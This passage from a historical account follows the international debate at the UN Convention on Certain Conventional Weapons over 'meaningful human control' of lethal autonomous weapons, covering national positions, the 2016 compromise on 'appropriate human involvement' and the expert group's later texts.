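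Switzerland objected that the adjectives "meaningful", "effective", "adequate" and "appropriate" had "no meaning by themselves", and said that states should discuss control in relation to a clearly identified goal. This objection applied to the American formula as much as to Article 36's. Switzerland also called the concept an ethical issue rather than a legal one. The United States likewise warned that states had to distinguish what the law prohibits from what is "morally undesirable".

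India said its doubts about meaningful human control had "deepened" since the first meeting. It did not think the concept could stand alone, and found its meaning, purpose and implications unclear. But it had also said in 2014 that states needed to go beyond legal considerations, because a military advantage held by a few countries would make them more willing to use force. A test of how well a commander controls a weapon does not address this problem, since the country with the best-controlled weapons could still be the most willing to use them.

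China accepted that many delegations supported the concept, but denied that the silent ones did too. This was a fair objection, since only 32 of the 90 countries attending had spoken in the opening debate. Later in the week China remarked that few developing countries were in the room. China's own position is easy to overstate. Reaching Critical Will's *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, a campaigners' account of the annual CCW meeting in November 2015, lists it among the states calling for a ban, but Boulanin's list of ban supporters, published four months later, leaves it out. In April China had asked what the disadvantages of a ban would be and had said that precaution was better than dealing with the aftermath, which showed sympathy for a ban but did not commit China to supporting one.

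Pakistan said it was "equally confused" by the concept, although it wanted a new CCW protocol to ban the weapons. Its 2014 remark best explains why, since a state that wants machines never to kill humans gains nothing from a standard that might let them do so under supervision.

### The states that took it up

Ireland called the concept "critical" to the international debate and wanted states to ask whether autonomous weapons were acceptable under the principles of humanity, and if so, under what conditions. In 2014 it had said, much like Article 36, that control must be effective and not just nominal. Croatia said that an international ban on weapons operating without meaningful human control "should not be something unthinkable".

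Poland was the first to shorten the phrase to "MHC" and suggested it as a starting point for national strategies. Its delegation took a military perspective and stressed that people had to remain accountable for a weapon's crucial functions.

Germany ruled out acquiring lethal autonomous weapons, saying it would not accept an autonomous system deciding over life and death "without any possibility for a human intervention". This standard was lower than Article 36's, because a possibility of intervening might mean only a veto, whereas the NGO wanted a person to judge each attack. Germany proposed measures to make states more open about their weapons reviews, but did not ask for a ban.

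Britain and Russia are harder to classify. In 2015 the British delegation listed ten questions that targeting staff ask before an attack, and said that this process was "fundamentally based upon human judgment". It said no robot could carry out the process with existing technology or any then envisaged. Yet Britain also repeated Burt's point about people setting the parameters of automatic defensive weapons. British doctrine used the word "autonomous" only for machines with a human level of understanding, so Britain could renounce autonomous weapons with little effect on its plans, but it still wanted no new rules.

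Russia moved further than most states toward accepting the phrase during 2015. It told the April meeting that the human role should grow as a weapon's autonomy grows, and spoke of the "unacceptability of losing control". It still had questions about the word "meaningful", and promised to do "serious homework". By November, according to Reaching Critical Will, it welcomed the fact that the April meeting had reaffirmed the importance of meaningful human control. But it said that more formal talks, which might turn the phrase into law, were premature because they would concern a "virtual technology" with no working models.

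### At the moment of attack, or earlier?

The dispute over wording reflected a disagreement about when a person has to act. Speaking for Article 36 at the first meeting, Nash (2014), in *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 15 May 2014*, called for "deliberative case by case judgements on the legality of individual attacks". Thilo Marauhn, a German law professor invited by the chair, placed responsibility at "the launching of the attack". The robot arms control committee, ICRAC, objected that this treated the launch as the final decision, although the machine would make another one afterwards.

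Nobody disputed that people should make judgments before an attack. Article 36 wanted weapons to be predictable, which requires good design and testing, and the United States said a commander must weigh many factors before using an autonomous weapon. The two disagreed over whether those earlier judgments could replace a judgment about the particular attack.

Israel had made the best case for this view in 2014. It argued that humans could limit a weapon to a certain territory, task or kind of target, and program it to hold fire and wait for instructions when the situation was unclear. Article 36, an NGO, recommended similar limits, but to keep each attack small enough for a commander to judge. Israel held that the limits could make a weapon lawful, case by case, without that further judgment. The difficulty with Israel's view is that the programmer has to foresee what an unclear situation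 looks like. If a civilian lorry resembles a military one closely enough, the weapon will not classify the situation as unclear, so it will not stop to wait for instructions.

Most of the phrase's supporters did not say which view they held, but Sweden insisted that humans must continue to make targeting decisions. Germany's wording, "possibility for a human intervention", could fit either view.

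### Did the phrase imply a ban?

After the April meeting, the Campaign said that meaningful human control "simply mirrors our call for a comprehensive ban". Wareham said that a prohibition would be a negative obligation and a requirement for human control would be a positive one, "but the result is the same". Poland had told the meeting that the concept was a useful framework "without any prejudice to the final result of our deliberation".

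The Campaign's claim follows if fully autonomous weapons are defined as weapons without meaningful human control, as Norway described them. Even then, a ban on these weapons would differ from a duty to control each attack. The Campaign wanted to ban development and production as well as use, whereas a commander can breach the duty only by attacking. The duty is also wider in one respect, because it would apply to a remotely operated weapon whose operator fires without knowing why. Most importantly, what any ban covered would still depend on what states agreed that meaningful human control requires.

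In *CCW experts meeting on autonomous weapons* (2015), a collection of its statements, Article 36 suggested that whether a state found the concept useful probably depended on whether it wanted to develop fully autonomous weapons. This fits the United States and Israel, which by the Campaign's account were the only two countries that explicitly kept that option open, but not Pakistan, which disliked the phrase but wanted a ban, or France, which disliked it but had no plans for the weapons. Christof Heyns, the UN investigator, told the April meeting of an "emerging consensus" that the concept could help to distinguish the acceptable forms of autonomous weapons, which implies that some forms would be acceptable.

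Greece asked what the legal basis would be for prohibiting a weapon that could comply fully with humanitarian law. The only principle it could think of was the Martens Clause, an old provision of the laws of war that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties contain no specific rule. Greece disliked the idea of machines deciding over life and death, but doubted that such a general principle would be enough. The United States argued that the clause prohibits no particular weapon and that weapons are lawful unless a rule forbids them, but Russia called the clause part of customary law and a significant barrier.

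Poland's reading is closer to how governments behaved. Boulanin separated the states that welcomed the concept as a framework for discussion from those that wanted a ban, and his first group included Germany, Japan and South Korea, none of which had asked for a ban. But at least one influential state shared the Campaign's reading, which campaigners had used to win support for the phrase. In November 2015 the United States called the phrase "too narrow" and, by Reaching Critical Will's account, tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons.

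That month the CCW's members could agree only to hold a third informal meeting, in April 2016, again under Biontino. They added that the experts could recommend further work to the convention's review conference in December 2016 if nobody objected.

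## What happened to the phrase in 2016, when states created a formal expert group?

On 13 November 2015, CCW members set the terms of the third expert meeting. The only new term, recorded by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2016), was that the experts "may agree by consensus on recommendations for further work" for the review conference to consider. The first two meetings had each produced only a chair's report, which no state had to endorse. Any state could block a recommendation, so its wording would show how far the supporters of "meaningful human control" could get the other states to agree.

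According to Reaching Critical Will, at least 11 delegations, including China and the Netherlands, had wanted to go straight to a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). A GGE is the CCW's formal working body, open to all its members, and earlier ones had led to negotiations on new protocols. Russia thought it was too early for one, so the November decision left the question to the experts.

### April 2016: more support and more formulas

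Representatives of 94 countries met in Geneva from 11 to 15 April 2016, and Biontino chaired again. Wareham wrote that delegates referred to meaningful human control throughout the week. Just Security's *The International Discussion Continues* (2016), a less partisan account by two attendees, one of them from the US Naval War College, likewise reports that a majority of states embraced "the undefined term". That can hardly mean a majority of the 94, since only 35 spoke in the general debate.

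The Netherlands went furthest in turning the phrase into policy. It announced that it did not support deploying weapons without meaningful human control, and that it would review this position in five years. It also said it could not support a moratorium. The Dutch, unlike the Campaign, read the phrase as a condition on deploying weapons that did not require anyone to stop developing them.

Japan and Poland used the phrase to define the weapons. Japan said that a lethal autonomous weapon would lack meaningful human control when it identified a target and decided to attack. Poland also preferred a definition based on meaningful human control, but wanted states to emphasise control over decision-making "and not over the effects". Article 36 would have found this hard to accept, because it argued that a commander is in control only if she can tell what the weapon is likely to hit. Jai Galliott,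 one of 34 invited speakers, used the phrase even more broadly, arguing that humans could remain in meaningful control even if they took no part in the decision to use lethal force.

Christof Heyns, the UN investigator, now used the phrase to define which autonomous weapons should be banned. In February he and another UN rapporteur had recommended prohibiting those "that require no meaningful human control", and he repeated the call in Geneva.

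The United States objected to the phrase on the first day. Meier (2016), in *U.S. Supports Continued Substantive Discussion of LAWS in the CCW*, said that the United States shared the concerns of many delegations and experts, who had called "meaningful human control" subjective and therefore hard to understand. He repeated that the human role in a weapon "is not limited to the moment of a decision to engage a target", so the United States still preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment".

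This second argument had lost some of its force because Roff and Moyes, in their paper for the meeting, had spread control over design, acquisition and use. A critic could no longer say that the phrase concerned only the moment of firing. The United States still resisted a fixed minimum level of control at that moment. Acheson (2016) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 3, No. 6* that its delegation argued that there was no "one size fits all" standard and that states needed "flexible policy standards". Acheson, who wrote for the campaigners at Reaching Critical Will, complained that this left unclear how much judgment an individual attack required.

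Meier also wanted to limit the subject to future weapons. He said that homing munitions, remotely piloted aircraft and defensive systems such as Patriot and Aegis were not "lethal autonomous weapons". Britain likewise wanted to leave out existing highly automated weapons. This excluded the shells and missiles on which Article 36 had based its case, as the French approach had done in 2015.

In the meantime, the United States proposed a non-binding document on best practices for weapons reviews. Meier said the document would not endorse developing autonomous weapons, but would help states that were considering them to examine them properly. China pointed to the "deficiencies" of states reviewing their own weapons, and India questioned whether such reviews had any benefit.

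Other delegations used their own terms. Britain spoke of an "intelligent partnership", in which autonomous systems assist the humans at the centre. Wareham had recorded Britain in 2014 as committed to meaningful human control, but UNA-UK's *Momentum builds for ban on killer robots, but progress is slow* (2016) criticised the government for not yet explicitly supporting the principle. Cuba wanted "oversight by a human controller" over targeting and attack. New Zealand insisted on human control over a weapon's critical functions, whether states understood it as "meaningful, appropriate or effective".

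Switzerland preferred to talk about tasks, and its working paper described autonomous weapons as systems that can carry out tasks governed by humanitarian law "in partial or full replacement of a human". The definition is wide because even partial replacement counts, and Switzerland thought it was too early to say which of these systems were unacceptable. That may be why such different states could support it. New Zealand and Canada endorsed the Swiss approach, and Russia, which declined to offer its own definition, called the paper "interesting" and recommended that states discuss it.

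Pakistan acknowledged that the phrase had "gained some traction" and provided an approach to increasingly autonomous weapons, but said that it did not meet the technological, legal and moral requirements. Pakistan still wanted a ban, as did 13 other states, including Algeria, Chile, Costa Rica, Mexico and Nicaragua, which had joined the call that week. The Netherlands, Japan and Poland, which had made the most practical use of the phrase, were not among the 14.

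### "Appropriate human involvement"

Biontino distributed a first draft of the recommendations on Tuesday. States argued over it for more than four hours in three rounds of informal consultations, and accepted the fourth version shortly before six on Friday evening. Campaigners attended, and Wareham asked states in the first round to keep clear language on human control. The consultations were off the record, so it is not publicly known who objected to which words.

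The states dropped "meaningful human control" from the sentence on the human role. Instead, they affirmed that views on "appropriate human involvement with regard to lethal force" and on delegating its use were of "critical importance". In his closing remarks, Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment. Wareham called the new phrase awkward.

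The compromise was uneven. Its adjective, "appropriate", was the American one. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than either "control" or "judgment", because even Article 36's person who presses a button whenever a light comes on is involved. The new phrase also no longer mentioned individual attacks. It referred to "lethal force", and read literally, that excluded the attacks on objects that Switzerland had wanted to include. Above all, the states had agreed only that views about human involvement were important, not that a human must be involved.

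Biontino went a little further in his own report. *Humanitarian arms control regimes*, by Davis, Boulanin and colleagues in the 2017 yearbook of the Stockholm peace institute SIPRI, lists the points of convergence he noted, including an emerging common understanding that delegating decisions over life and death to a machine would be morally unacceptable. It also gives "appropriate human involvement" as his wording. Biontino presented the report to a preparatory meeting in September 2016, and Roele (2016), in *CCW Report*, summarises him as saying that "meaningful and effective human control" needed further investigation. Simon-Michel had recorded much the same view in 2014.

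The recommendations on the next step were just as cautious. The review conference "may decide to establish" a GGE to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options". The group should identify the characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons, draw up a working definition and consider how international law applied. It would then examine a long list of topics, from accountability and ethics to arms races and cyber operations. Neither Wareham's summary of that list nor the one by Davis and colleagues mentions human control. The phrase "meaningful human control" had let governments put off defining "autonomous", but the recommendations again called for a definition.

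Several delegations accepted the text without enthusiasm. China said it was not satisfied but could live with it, and Cuba called it a compromise. India asked for and got the words "in the context of LAWS" (the CCW's abbreviation for the weapons) after the reference to weapons reviews. Russia described the recommendations as "informal" and said they would not prejudge the outcome in December. According to a firsthand account in Just Security, a Russian representative also warned that Russia might withdraw from the consensus if the new group became more than a place for discussion.

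### The December decision

Most governments that spoke at the preparatory meeting, from 31 August to 2 September, wanted the formal group. Roele lists 27 states and the European Union as explicitly endorsing it. The list includes China, although Davis and colleagues report that China and Russia had expressed the strongest doubts at the informal talks in April. Wareham's statement that nobody spoke against the group refers to the public debate. India was vaguer, supporting "continued consideration" of the subject. The United States agreed with Russia that a formal group was premature and wanted more informal discussion first.

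Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2016) now quoted the compromise wording. It told the delegates that it agreed on the "critical importance" of views on appropriate human involvement, and that this was a key topic for the group.

The Fifth Review Conference met from 12 to 16 December 2016 under Tehmina Janjua, Pakistan's ambassador, and 89 CCW members took part. By then, according to Davis and colleagues, Russia was the only one still calling the group premature. But it did not stop the decision, which the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) records as follows:

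- The group would be open to all members and would meet for ten days in 2017, with Amandeep Singh Gill of India as chair.
- It would work "adhering to the agreed recommendations" of April.
- It would report to the annual meeting of CCW members in November 2017.

In April many states had supported about six weeks of meetings over two years. Even the ten days depended partly on money, since the first week would be held the following April only if members met the financial conditions by 1 March. Otherwise it would move to August. In the end the group met only in November, for five days.

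Russia's reasons for letting the decision through can only be inferred, but it gave up little by doing so. The group could explore and recommend options, but any treaty would need a further decision by consensus. Blocking the decision might have driven the talks out of the CCW. Wareham pointed out that this had already happened with landmines and cluster munitions, on which other states had negotiated treaties elsewhere after the CCW failed to deal with them adequately. Mexico had said in April that negotiations on autonomous weapons did not need to take place in the CCW. Russia could have refused to join a treaty made elsewhere, but it could not have vetoed the text. The same was true of the United States, which had expressed reservations in September but did not oppose the decision in December.

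In the week's most notable move, China questioned in a position paper whether existing international law was adequate for autonomous weapons and supported a legally binding instrument on their use, similar to the protocol on blinding lasers. Davis and colleagues describe China as the first permanent member of the Security Council to argue that these weapons required new law. But a rule on use would not necessarily prevent a state from developing them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (2016) welcomed the Chinese statement but did not include China in its count of supporters of a ban, which had reached 19 after Argentina, Guatemala, Panama, Peru and Venezuela joined.

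The decision contains no wording on the human role. "Appropriate human involvement" became part of the mandate only through the reference to the April recommendations. The group had no authority to negotiate, and its mandate covered only 2017. The decision also did not include a request for the document on weapons reviews that the United States had proposed. At the preparatory meeting, Pakistan, Russia, India and China had objected to the prominence of reviews in the draft declaration. The final declaration urged states to conduct reviews but did not describe how. SIPRI later explained that the states had purposely left the mandate broad because, after three years of talks, they still held very different views of the problem and what to do about it.

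### The wording since 2017

The expert group at first avoided the word "control". Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises the guiding principles that CCW members endorsed in 2019. One is that "human-machine interaction" should ensure that any use of the weapons complies with international law. In its report that year, the group called human judgement "essential" and concluded that people could exercise responsibility in various ways across a weapon's life cycle. Both points were close to the American position of 2015.

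A draft of November 2024 used the word "control" again. It would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". This wording combines the rival nouns, "control" and "judgement", with a version of the American adjective "appropriate".

The group adopted its final text in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes that weakened it. The final version covers only humanitarian law, and no longer refers to ethics or to the design and development of weapons. It also omits predictability and reliability, which Article 36 listed as elements of meaningful human control in 2016. Human Rights Watch still considered the text sufficient for negotiating a treaty, and urged states to adopt a negotiating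 mandate at the CCW's review conference that November.
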